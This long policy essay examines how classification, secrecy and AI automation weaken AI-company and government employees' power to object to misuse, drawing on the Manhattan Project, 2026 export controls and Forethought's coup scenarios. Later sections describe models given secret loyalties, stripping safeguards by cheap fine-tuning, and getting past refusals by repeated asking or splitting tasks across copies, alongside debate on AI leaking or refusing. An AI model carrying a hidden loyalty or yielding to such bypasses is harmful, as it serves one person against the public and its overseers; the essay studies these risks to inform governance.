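Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no agency has authority to classify AI research and that Congress would have to grant it explicitly. Researchers could still challenge such a law on free-speech grounds. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. To stop publication of protected research, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to the public.

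| Legal route | Model weights | Training methods | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified contract | Versions made for the government | Methods developed under the contract | No |
| Invention secrecy order | Hardly ever | Only if the company applies for a patent | No |
| Atomic Energy Act | Possibly, if the model can reveal nuclear weapon designs | No | No |
| A similar law for AI | Yes | Yes, if it survives a free-speech challenge | Yes |

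The easiest way for the government to classify frontier AI work is to get a company to agree to a classified contract. Each employee then has to decide whether to apply for a clearance, and she probably has the most freedom to object at this point, because nobody can force her to apply. If enough researchers with scarce skills declined together, the project would struggle to start. They would not have committed a crime, although the company might dismiss them.

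### What would change for staff

Those who did apply would face screening. Investigators examine an applicant's foreign contacts, debts, drug use and past conduct, often for months. The government's guidelines treat releasing an employer's confidential information without authorisation as a sign of unreliability. A researcher who had once leaked a safety warning might therefore fail, which would keep some of the boldest objectors out of the project.

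Many foreign nationals would have to stop working on the most advanced models, because the government gives clearances almost exclusively to US citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who couldn't get a clearance is lower, since many of the foreign-born have become citizens and some of the foreign-educated are Americans. In a separate count, 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. AI companies don't publish their own figures.

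Each cleared researcher would be harder to replace because fewer people would be eligible. In the earlier example, 50 researchers who each took six months to replace could cost their employer $300 million by leaving. If each replacement also needed nine months to get a clearance, the loss would be $750 million. Secrecy could make a mass resignation more damaging, but it would also make one much harder to organise.

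Classification would make it harder for employees to object together, mainly because of compartmentalisation. Even a cleared employee may not know what the system is for or who else objects to it. In Granovetter's threshold model, each person joins a walkout once a certain number of others have, so 100 employees with thresholds from 0 to 99 would all walk out if they could see one another. If they were divided at random into ten sealed groups of ten, the person with threshold 0 would still walk out, but the person with threshold 1 would have only a 1 in 11 chance of being in the same group. Otherwise the protest would end with one person, and at most ten could join it.

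Classification would make open letters very difficult. Staff on a secret project might not be allowed to tell an outside organiser where they worked, so organisers could not verify signers as they did for the February 2026 letter. Staff could still petition their superiors, but they could not seek support from the press or the public by describing what they objected to.

Moving to a rival would also be harder. California's ban on non-compete clauses would still let a researcher change jobs, but she could not use or discuss the classified part of what she knew, which might be the part a rival wanted. If she discussed it anyway, she would risk prison rather than a lawsuit. If the government had brought all the most advanced work into one project, no rival would be doing the same work.

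### The Manhattan Project

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb worked under nearly all these restrictions. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up, and he asked to leave.

The details of what followed come mainly from Rotblat's own account, an essay he wrote 40 years later, in 1985. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that parts of it were false, and they let him leave on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He told his colleagues he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He left on Christmas Eve, and a box of his papers disappeared on the journey.

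Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. His departure did not slow the bomb's development, and because he had to hide his reason, it couldn't encourage anyone else to leave. He wrote that many colleagues stayed because they were curious about the science, while others feared for their careers.

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected from within instead. In June 1945 a committee of seven, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would lead to a nuclear arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before international observers. Franck took the committee's report to Washington but couldn't see the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and left it with an aide. Days later four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, advised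 that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The government's advisory committee on the bomb kept to its recommendation of a surprise attack.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. About 70 Chicago scientists signed the version of the petition dated 17 July. Szilard also sent a copy to Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer discouraged its circulation. To avoid breaking secrecy, Szilard sent the petition through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office. Truman was abroad and almost certainly never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and the Army then stopped Szilard from publishing the petition.

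Secrecy was only part of the reason the petition failed. Chicago had finished most of its share of the work, so its scientists could no longer stop the bomb by refusing to continue. The people at Los Alamos could still have stopped it, but most of them never saw the petition. Many scientists also disagreed with Szilard. In a poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory that July, the most popular option, chosen by 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender.

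The scientists had more success once the bomb was public knowledge. In late 1945 they campaigned openly against a bill that many thought would give the military too much control over atomic energy. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian commission. The act also created the born-secret category.

That commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance in June 1954, one day before it was due to expire. The charges covered his past ties to communists and his opposition to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission said it based its decision on his associations and character, not his opinions. It did have other grounds, since Oppenheimer had admitted lying to security officers. But his opponents plainly wanted to end his influence over nuclear policy, and other advisers could see what they might lose by disagreeing openly. In 2022 the energy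 secretary cancelled the decision, calling the process flawed.

### Partial secrecy in 2026

No American AI company is known to have classified all its frontier research, but copies of commercial models already run on secret networks. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases, escorted by armed guards. The laboratory's Venado supercomputer has no connection to outside networks, so someone had to carry the model in. OpenAI's engineers knew how they had trained o3, but they couldn't see what the laboratory's staff asked it. Google's employees complained in their April 2026 letter that they couldn't see how models were used on classified networks.

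Axios reported in February 2026 that OpenAI wanted some of its researchers to have security clearances so that they could track how the Pentagon used its models and advise on risks. Clearances would help keep these employees informed, but a cleared researcher who saw something alarming couldn't describe it to her uncleared colleagues. She could warn a few cleared managers and officials but not start a petition. The government could also remove her from the role by withdrawing her clearance.

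The company might not be able to act on her warning either. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Its stated reason is to protect troops, who could die if a supplier switched off a system during an operation. But the rule also prevents engineers from switching off a system that officials are misusing.

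A week after that memorandum, the government showed that it could cut off a company's staff from their own models without classifying anything. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for every customer.

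The letter warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to The State of AI, citing Bloomberg. The letter also raised a risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and argued that other companies' models could find the same minor software flaws without any bypass.

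On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The legal basis for the controls is disputed. Mayer Brown notes that the department had long advised companies that remote access to software was not an export, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. The department could still impose a similar order on any other laboratory. Just Security cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring all foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, until the industry objected.

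| Arrangement | What company staff can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model on a classified network | How they trained the model, and any contract terms their managers share | What users ask, what the model answers and what officials do with the answers |
| Cleared company researchers | For the few with access, whatever use the government lets them observe | For everyone else, no more than before |
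| June 2026 export-control order | That the order existed, and the company's account of its terms | The government's full evidence; for foreign staff, the restricted models |

Anthropic was able to announce the export controls order and dispute it the same day. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government had not published its letter. If officials had been able to classify the letter, the staff who lost access might never have learned why, and customers would have had little idea whom to blame.

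Some of the rules for AI companies are already secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government previews of new models that pass a classified threshold, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains. The administration reportedly finished the framework for these previews in August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Employees who don't know what a rule says can't easily object that officials are breaking it.

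### The case for secrecy

Governments have good reasons to keep some AI work secret. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing weights. Safety tests can be dangerous too, because testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon may produce usable instructions.

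Scientists have sometimes wanted secrecy themselves. Szilard, whose 1945 petition failed because of secrecy, had been among the first to argue for it. Mark and Scher recount that he led physicists in withholding atomic research before the Manhattan Project began. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists, whose own measurements of graphite were wrong, turned to heavy water but never obtained enough of it.

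Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit papers, accepts that model weights should stay secret. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he objects to hiding what the most advanced systems can do and how their developers decide whether they are safe. He expects a company's leaders would keep AGI secret for months while using it to build even more powerful systems. Only a few dozen people would check whether the AI was trustworthy, and an equally small group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

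Kokotajlo also thinks that leaders who wanted to misuse AGI would tell the president about it early. A president who first learned of the project from an employee might shut it down, but one who had already agreed to keep it secret would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. Involving the White House could therefore leave employees with one fewer place to take a complaint, even though it sounds like a safeguard.

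He once thought openness would make the race to AGI worse, but now believes that rivals will race almost as hard without it and that China will learn most of the secrets by spying. The Manhattan Project supports his point about spying. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union while most of Congress knew nothing about the project. But one failure doesn't show that secrecy never slows a rival, and publishing a sudden jump in capability could persuade other governments to spend much more on catching up.

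Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their best internal test results and their arguments that the systems are safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models. Employees could criticise the safety arguments publicly without asking permission. This would preserve much of their freedom to object while keeping the weights secret. It would work less well for military uses, because what must be kept secret is often the planned use.

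*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) also opposes a secret, military-led project, arguing that it would concentrate power and make the public distrust AI. The paper favours a civilian programme modelled on the Apollo moon landings. Martell used to be the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

### Designs for dissent inside a secret project

A government that built AGI in secret could still give staff formal ways to object. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement. A surrogate would present the case to keep the objector anonymous, and the objector could appeal if she lost. But anonymity would be hard to preserve in a small compartment, where only two or three people might know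 the facts behind a complaint.

The panel would have to reach a decision, which matters because officials can easily ignore a channel that only collects complaints. In January 2017 about 1,000 American diplomats used the State Department's dissent channel to oppose President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. His spokesman told them to accept the policy or leave, and that version of the ban stayed in force until courts blocked it.

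Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any technical employee halt a training run immediately if they saw an extreme and imminent danger. The employee would have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line. A saboteur could abuse the power to halt training, but an unjustified halt would delay the project by only about an hour.

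This would protect better against a dangerous model than against a leader who misused a safe one, since the misuse would probably begin after training. To guard against misuse, her proposal relies on a civilian board of technical experts. A large majority of the board would have to agree before anyone used a new model inside the project or gave it access to more data and systems. If officials wanted to connect a model to police databases, for example, an employee could raise an objection with the board before it voted.

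Congress would have to give the board legal authority, and its members would need protection from dismissal by the president whose project they were supervising. That protection may be hard to provide, since Congress tried to make the Merit Systems Protection Board independent too, but the courts let the president dismiss its members.

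## What leverage is left when AI does the employees' work?

A dissent panel or an independent board can protect employees who object, but leaders take objections seriously mainly because they need the objectors' work. If AI can do that work, leaders may no longer have to listen.

The central worry in Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups is that leaders who can use AI workers will no longer need people's cooperation. A general planning a coup has had to persuade soldiers to join. In mature democracies soldiers rarely join, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A president who wants to persecute his opponents needs officials to open files and police to make arrests, and any of them can refuse, stall or leak. AI workers would need no persuading if their developers had trained them to obey one person. After a takeover, strikes would do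 little harm to a ruler whose economy ran on AI, and he could replace even the allies who had helped him.

The argument, which Forethought published in April 2025, depends on AI far more capable than anything then in use. These systems would outperform the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design, and robots could fully replace soldiers. Forethought expects strong pressure to make such systems follow the law, and its scenarios show how leaders might overcome that pressure.

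### A company, an army and a government

In the company scenario, management overrules engineers who want ethical limits on the AI that will replace senior engineers. The engineers have leverage while they are building the AI, but they will lose most of it once the AI does their jobs, and there may then be no engineer left to notice if the AI has a secret loyalty.

In the military scenario, an army rushes to buy robots because of tension with a rival power, and the robots may obey the head of state even when his orders are illegal. This could be dangerous even if the robots replace only some of the soldiers. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. If 2,000 loyal troops could seize the capital of a country with an army of 100,000 while the rest hesitated, a president would need to automate only 2% of the army.

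In the government scenario, a popular president announces that AI throughout the executive branch will put his directives first and only minimally check whether they are legal. The press protests and officials resign, but the president goes ahead and the courts allow it. Resignations normally hurt a leader by leaving work undone, but these vacate posts that the president already wanted to fill with AI, and he may no longer need to dismiss the officials himself.

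A government could also weaken the check its employees provide without replacing any of them. Many governments have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could have every opponent's tax returns examined for errors while leaving supporters alone. Even if all the existing tax inspectors refused to take part, it might make little difference.

### How much work can a refusal stop?

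Suppose AI does a share *a* of an organisation's work, people do the rest, and a fraction *q* of those people refuse. If each task contributes to output separately, the organisation loses (1 − *a*) × *q* of its output.

In OpenAI's 2023 revolt, 97% of employees signed the letter. If the signers had stopped working when AI did none of the company's work, OpenAI would have lost 97% of its output. If AI had been doing 90% of the work, it would have lost 0.1 × 0.97, or 9.7%. To avoid a loss of that size, leaders would give way over a small contract but probably not over anything they cared about.

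This formula assumes that the AI's 90% is useful without the people's 10%. If nothing can ship until people have done their part, a refusal by 97% of them cuts output to 3% of normal, however much of the other work AI does. The refusal might even do more damage than before, because a company whose AI had raised its output fivefold would lose five times as much output each day its staff stopped work. Partial automation can therefore increase employees' leverage, as long as the tasks left to them are essential.

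But leaders may not need all the people they employ. OpenAI had 770 employees in 2023, and 23 of them didn't sign the letter threatening to quit. If AI did 90% of the work and the company still had 770 staff, the remaining work would need only 77 of them. The 23 could do 30% of it if they had the right skills, leaving 70% undone. If 90% of the staff refused instead of 97%, the other 77 could do all of it.

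| How the work fits together | Loss if AI does none of it | Loss if AI does 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Each task contributes separately | 97% | 9.7% |
| Human tasks are essential, and nobody can cover for a colleague | 97% | 97% |
| Human tasks are essential, and those who stay can cover | 97% | 70% |

These losses continue only while the refusal lasts. In the bargaining account, the total loss also depends on how long leaders need to replace the people who refuse, and AI could shorten that from months to days for any job it learns to do. Staff who do an essential task therefore have this leverage only until AI learns to do it.

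### How much AI does at Anthropic

Anthropic, which has published the most detailed figures, reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. That figure doesn't justify putting 0.9 into the formula. One guess, in a Redwood Research post, is that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value.

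The share of research that AI leads is much lower. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work Claude led. If AI actually did 26% of the work and each task contributed separately, a refusal by 97% of staff would reduce the company's output by 72%.

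In a typical session with Anthropic's coding tool, the person still makes most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found this by analysing about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It also found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

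That division may not last. Choosing the next step is a large part of a researcher's work, and Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better one than a human researcher at difficult points in real research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR, which attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. According to Globaia's summary, the speed-up came mainly from AI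 helping researchers. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

So Anthropic's researchers are still necessary, and probably more productive than ever, but it is harder to tell which of their tasks are essential. As a discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa shows, if researchers spent half their time on work other than coding that they couldn't skip, even instant coding could at most double their output. The people doing that other work would then have great leverage. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible ones. The redacted information would help employees work out whose refusal would hurt the company most. Anthropic's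 stated reason for its redactions, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that the information could help other developers move faster.

### Approvals that still need a person

Rules can also make people necessary. A federal court won't accept a filing from the government without a lawyer's signature, a judge has to approve a search warrant, and two officers have to turn keys to launch a missile. At AI companies, people generally approve the release of a new model and control who can alter its weights. Technicians still have to install and repair the computers in data centres, though they rarely know what the computers are running.

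An approval requirement is weaker when the leader can easily change it or find someone else to sign. In 2004, when the Justice Department refused to certify a surveillance order, Alberto Gonzales signed it instead. A chief executive can usually rewrite an internal approval rule quickly, but a president needs Congress to change a statute and can't appoint a new judge whenever one refuses a warrant.

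When only a few people hold the necessary approvals, they can coordinate more easily than 700 engineers, and each refusal counts for more. But a leader also has fewer people to win over, and can offer each of them a large bonus or select them for loyalty. Forethought worries that executives and senior officials will demand unrestricted and unmonitored access to the most powerful models, citing productivity or national security. Employees would find it hard to prevent this.

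### Could the AI refuse instead?

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, it might also take over their role in refusing illegitimate orders. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its model Claude should think and behave. In it, the company argues that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed many people's help, and that replacing those people with AI could remove a check. It asks Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when the request comes from Anthropic. In the 2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI ruled out the use of its models for persecution or mass surveillance.

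Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make a narrower proposal in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to build AI agents that refuse to break a core set of laws, such as criminal and constitutional law, whoever gives the order. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", and think the limit matters most for agents that governments use. Forethought recommends much the same rule but adds others, partly because some dangerous acts may be legal. For instance, no law clearly forbids a company from giving its model a secret loyalty. A law-following AI would also accept most of what "any lawful use" terms allow.

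In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to *THE Journal*, a magazine about technology in education, models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The company had not yet used the draft in training. The draft's approach protects people well against an AI that pursues its own aims. It is less clear how well it would protect them against a leader with legitimate authority and bad intentions, because obeying that leader could count as human control.

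A refusal by AI would have some advantages over a refusal by people. An AI model has no mortgage or pension to lose. Employees have to find out who agrees with them before they dare to act, whereas thousands of copies of one model would probably all respond to an order similarly. But this similarity is also a serious weakness, because an error in the model's training could make every copy comply, while a ruler with 10,000 human police officers can't change all their minds overnight.

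A leader can also make the same request to an AI repeatedly. If a model agrees to a forbidden request 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, there is a 63% chance that it will agree at least once in 100 attempts. A human official would remember the first 99 requests and might report them. The leader could also split the plan into harmless-looking parts and give each to a separate copy of the model. Forethought therefore wants developers to log what people ask internal models to do and look for suspicious patterns across many sessions. Someone independent of the leader would have to read the logs.

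### The Pentagon and models that rarely refuse

A customer that dislikes refusals can ask for a model that makes fewer of them. The contract document that Biddle obtained defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI was to test and refine them for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, took the phrase to mean few safeguards or none. OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase is in any contract in force. The classified agreement that OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026 has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all its text, so outsiders can't check whether the phrase appears there.

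The document is good evidence of what someone at the Pentagon wanted, even if OpenAI refused it. Google and xAI had already partly met such demands. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that both companies accepted "all lawful use" terms and removed some restrictions built into their models.

The Pentagon has a serious reason for wanting fewer refusals. A model that misread the situation and stopped helping halfway through a rescue could get people killed. After US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude, a question Anthropic described as routine. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, recalling his fear that "some refusal" in the next operation would leave troops at risk.

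The episode also suggests that automation moves some leverage from employees to the company that supplies the AI. In February an official admitted to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rival models were "just behind" in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The Pentagon had almost finished replacing Claude by September, so Anthropic's advantage lasted about seven months. Anthropic's executives, rather than its staff, decided how to use that advantage.

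### Retraining and disobedience

An owner who controls a model's weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and this may be cheap. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers have since made it harder for customers to do this, but those defences don't apply to the developers' own leaders.

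Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that they would still help. Some would-be autocrats would act only if they happened to have an obedient AI workforce. To remove a published rule, a leader would also need someone to carry out the order and keep quiet about it. While people still do the retraining, they can refuse to train away the model's willingness to refuse. Once AI can retrain AI without supervision, that protection mostly disappears.

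AI that trains its successors could also pass on its faults. Anthropic has warned that rare cases of misalignment could compound over generations, "growing more frequent but less understood", as The Decoder reports. A rule against helping with a coup might weaken in the same way, without anyone ordering the change.

The opposite objection is that a model willing to disobey would be dangerous even if nobody tampered with it. In the essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a researcher affiliated with OpenAI and Harvard shares Forethought's fear of government AI that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign, but thinks relying on a model's character to prevent this is "doomed to fail". He thinks Edward Snowden's disclosures were good for civil liberties but would not want an "AI Snowden" leaking secrets, and considers it undemocratic for companies to build one. A model also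 knows too little to judge, because on a classified network it sees only what its users show it, while a human worker can go home, read the news and talk to neighbours.

These objections are strong against an AI that leaks documents or sabotages an operation, but weaker against one that openly declines a task, because its users can see the refusal and a person can still do the work. Anthropic's constitution draws roughly this line by letting Claude act as a conscientious objector but asking it not to deceive its overseers, resist shutdown or, for now, report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. The remaining problem is what Claude should count as illegitimate. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court might each insist that the other was breaking the law, and a model that refused orders from the side acting within the law could help a coup succeed.

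The essay favors using AI to watch officials instead. An agency could safely show an AI monitor more secrets than it would show a human inspector, because people could erase the monitor's memory after each inspection. Officials also couldn't hide wrongdoing by giving the monitor too many documents to read. This seems more promising than relying on AI to refuse, but a monitor's report achieves nothing unless it reaches a court, an inspector general or a committee willing to act. A leader who controls the monitor could also retrain it.

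### Companies will probably lose the check first

AI developers are automating their own work faster than almost anyone else, because their models are especially good at coding and their staff know how to use them. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The forecast is shaky because the trend starts in February 2026. No law requires an AI company to keep its researchers, but if the forecast is even roughly right, they have a year or two in which a threat to stop work would still put pressure on their employer.

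Government agencies will probably lose the check that employees provide more slowly than AI developers will. Automating the physical work of soldiers and police requires robots as well as software. Laws give many powers to particular officials, and agencies buy technology slowly. But office work is already changing. The Pentagon said that its GenAI.mil platform had cut many tasks "from months to days", according to DW. That is the Pentagon's own account, and it doesn't show that the platform has replaced anyone whose refusal would have mattered.

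The check could weaken much sooner in surveillance and target selection, which consist mostly of sorting information. In 2004, Robert Mueller's threat to withdraw the FBI from President Bush's secret surveillance programme worked partly because Bush needed the bureau to follow up the programme's leads. A future president might have AI investigate most of the leads. People would still have to make the arrests, but they would know less about where the names came from.

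## Would insiders have more power in a company or in a government AGI project, and should they?

As long as AI projects need people, those people's power depends partly on who employs them. Two published arguments favour leaving AGI to companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that companies build AGI, sell shares worldwide and follow rules set by the host government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares having several Western projects with merging them into one. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, although it calls the answer very unclear. Employees are a small part of both arguments, but much of the reasoning applies to them.

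### The case for companies

Staff at a company can leave for a rival, which they couldn't do if one project employed everyone working on the most advanced AI. Rivals also help the staff who stay. Forethought points out that rivals have a commercial reason to expose malpractice and employ experts who can recognise it, so a secret loyalty would probably be harder to hide. The main objection is that a researcher who leaves takes her skills but not the model or the contract, and her new employer may have accepted the same government terms. Competition also gives leaders a reason to hurry, and therefore to overrule cautious staff.

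Company staff can also speak more freely, since breaking a confidentiality agreement usually leads to a lawsuit rather than prison. Bostrom argues that companies are part of civil society and more transparent than a project run by "the security state". He notes that even Harry Truman didn't learn of the Manhattan Project until President Roosevelt had died. But company engineers can't report on activity that is hidden from them, such as how officials use a model on a classified network.

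The most relevant part of Bostrom's case is that a company adds a second veto. Suppose officials would approve a certain misuse of AI half the time, and a company's leaders would independently agree to help half the time. The misuse would then go ahead 50% of the time in a government project, but only 25% of the time if officials needed the company's consent.

The two decisions are not independent if the government can punish a company for refusing. If threats raise the company's chance of agreeing to 90%, the misuse goes ahead 45% of the time. Officials can also approach several companies. If there are three and each has a 50% chance of agreeing, at least one will agree 87.5% of the time, and the misuse goes ahead about 44% of the time. Having several companies makes it easier for staff to leave, but it also makes it harder for any one company to block what the government wants.

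### The case for a government project

Federal employees and soldiers have legal grounds for refusing an illegal order, but they usually have to guess whether a court will agree that it is illegal. *Civil Servant Suits*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, calls civil servants' right to resist unlawful orders "rarely exercised and little understood". It argues that judges should let officials sue to find out whether an order is lawful. This would remove much of the risk of guessing wrong, but judges could end up reviewing almost every executive order that needs civil servants' help. The staff of a secret project would gain least, because the existing law on refusing orders leaves out the main intelligence agencies.

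Most career officials are also harder to dismiss than company staff, although on a classified project an agency can withdraw an objector's clearance instead.

A government project would have an inspector general with legal power to demand records and take complaints from staff. Few companies have an investigator with that much independence from the chief executive. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that their offices have the technical expertise to examine an AGI project.

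Courts and Congress have some powers over a government project that they lack over a company. The Constitution limits searches by the government but generally not by private firms, and an agency needs continued funding from Congress, while a rich company can fund itself. However, Chertoff and Bulman-Pozen (2025), in *The Administrative State’s Second Face*, argue that the Supreme Court has restrained agencies that regulate business while showing "solicitude for national security". A government AGI project would almost certainly count as national security.

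Ingber (2018), in *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State*, argues that officials get their power to resist largely from courts and Congress, which write and enforce the rules that protect them. She concludes that resistance inside the government can't replace those outside checks and would fail if they did. An official's right to refuse gives little protection if judges defer to the president and Congress won't investigate.

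### Illegal surveillance

Suppose an agency orders its analysts to use AI to identify the organisers of lawful protests from phone and camera records, without warrants. If a company built the model, its engineers would probably never find out. The analysts, their managers and the agency's lawyers would know, and the technicians who connected the databases might. Only people who know about the order could refuse to help, and they would be mostly the same people if the government had built the model itself.

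The lawyers would have the best chance of stopping the order, as in 2004, when Justice Department officials forced President Bush to change his surveillance programme. If the lawyers approved the order, an analyst could still complain to an inspector general, but the surveillance might continue for months in the meantime.

A private developer would add a useful check if the agency needed the developer's engineers to adapt the model. The engineers would have to learn something about the task, so they could refuse, and their company might support them. Otherwise, who built the model makes little difference in this case.

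### A model secretly loyal to one person

Suppose a chief executive has a few engineers secretly train a model to be loyal to him. Those engineers would know, and colleagues who check the training data or test the model might notice something odd. Any of them could refuse to continue and, if the work was unclassified, take the evidence to the FBI the same day. No law clearly forbids giving a model a secret loyalty, but selling it to customers who believe it is impartial might be fraud. The government would have good reason to investigate, especially if it was one of the customers.

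In a government project, an engineer who found that the director had done this could tell an inspector general, and the president would presumably want to know. But if the model served the president, every official she could lawfully tell in the executive branch would work for the president, so her best hope would be the congressional intelligence committees.

A company is therefore probably the better place to expose a secret loyalty, mainly because the state is outside the company and can act against it. That advantage disappears if the chief executive and the president are working together. Neither setting helps much if AI does the training and no engineer sees the evidence.

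### A lawful but dangerous military use

Finally, suppose an elected government decides, with its lawyers' approval, to let AI weapons attack without a person approving each strike. Testers think the model makes too many mistakes. Officers and civil servants would know the most about the plan but would have little right to refuse, because the orders would be lawful. They could argue and object in writing, and the civilians could resign. The policy would probably go ahead unless Congress stopped it.

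Company staff would know less than government staff, perhaps only the general terms of the contract. But they could resign or petition, and their company could decline to supply the model. When Anthropic refused in 2026, the government punished it and had almost finished replacing its model about seven months later. So company staff have more power over a lawful policy than government staff do, but mostly to delay it. That power is also much harder to justify than the power to stop a crime.

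### Private developers under close state direction

A real AGI project might fall somewhere between a company and a government project. Bostrom lists several ways in which the US government already controls private defence contractors. It is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, places its own staff in their factories, and can order them to put its needs first. He expects AGI to need even closer ties if it develops faster than officials can write rules. The options he considers include regular meetings, government representatives inside the company, and "soft nationalization", in which the company could stay in private hands while the state directed much of its work.

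For employees, this could combine the secrecy of government work with the insecurity of private employment.

| | Ordinary company | Company doing classified work under state direction | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty for revealing secrets | Lawsuit | Prison | Prison for classified information |
| Protection from dismissal | Little | Little | Strong for most career staff, weaker in intelligence and policy posts |
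| Strike over working conditions | Legal | Legal, though a court can suspend it in an emergency | A crime |
| Move to a rival | Easy for scarce staff | Possible, without using classified knowledge | Possible, without using classified knowledge |

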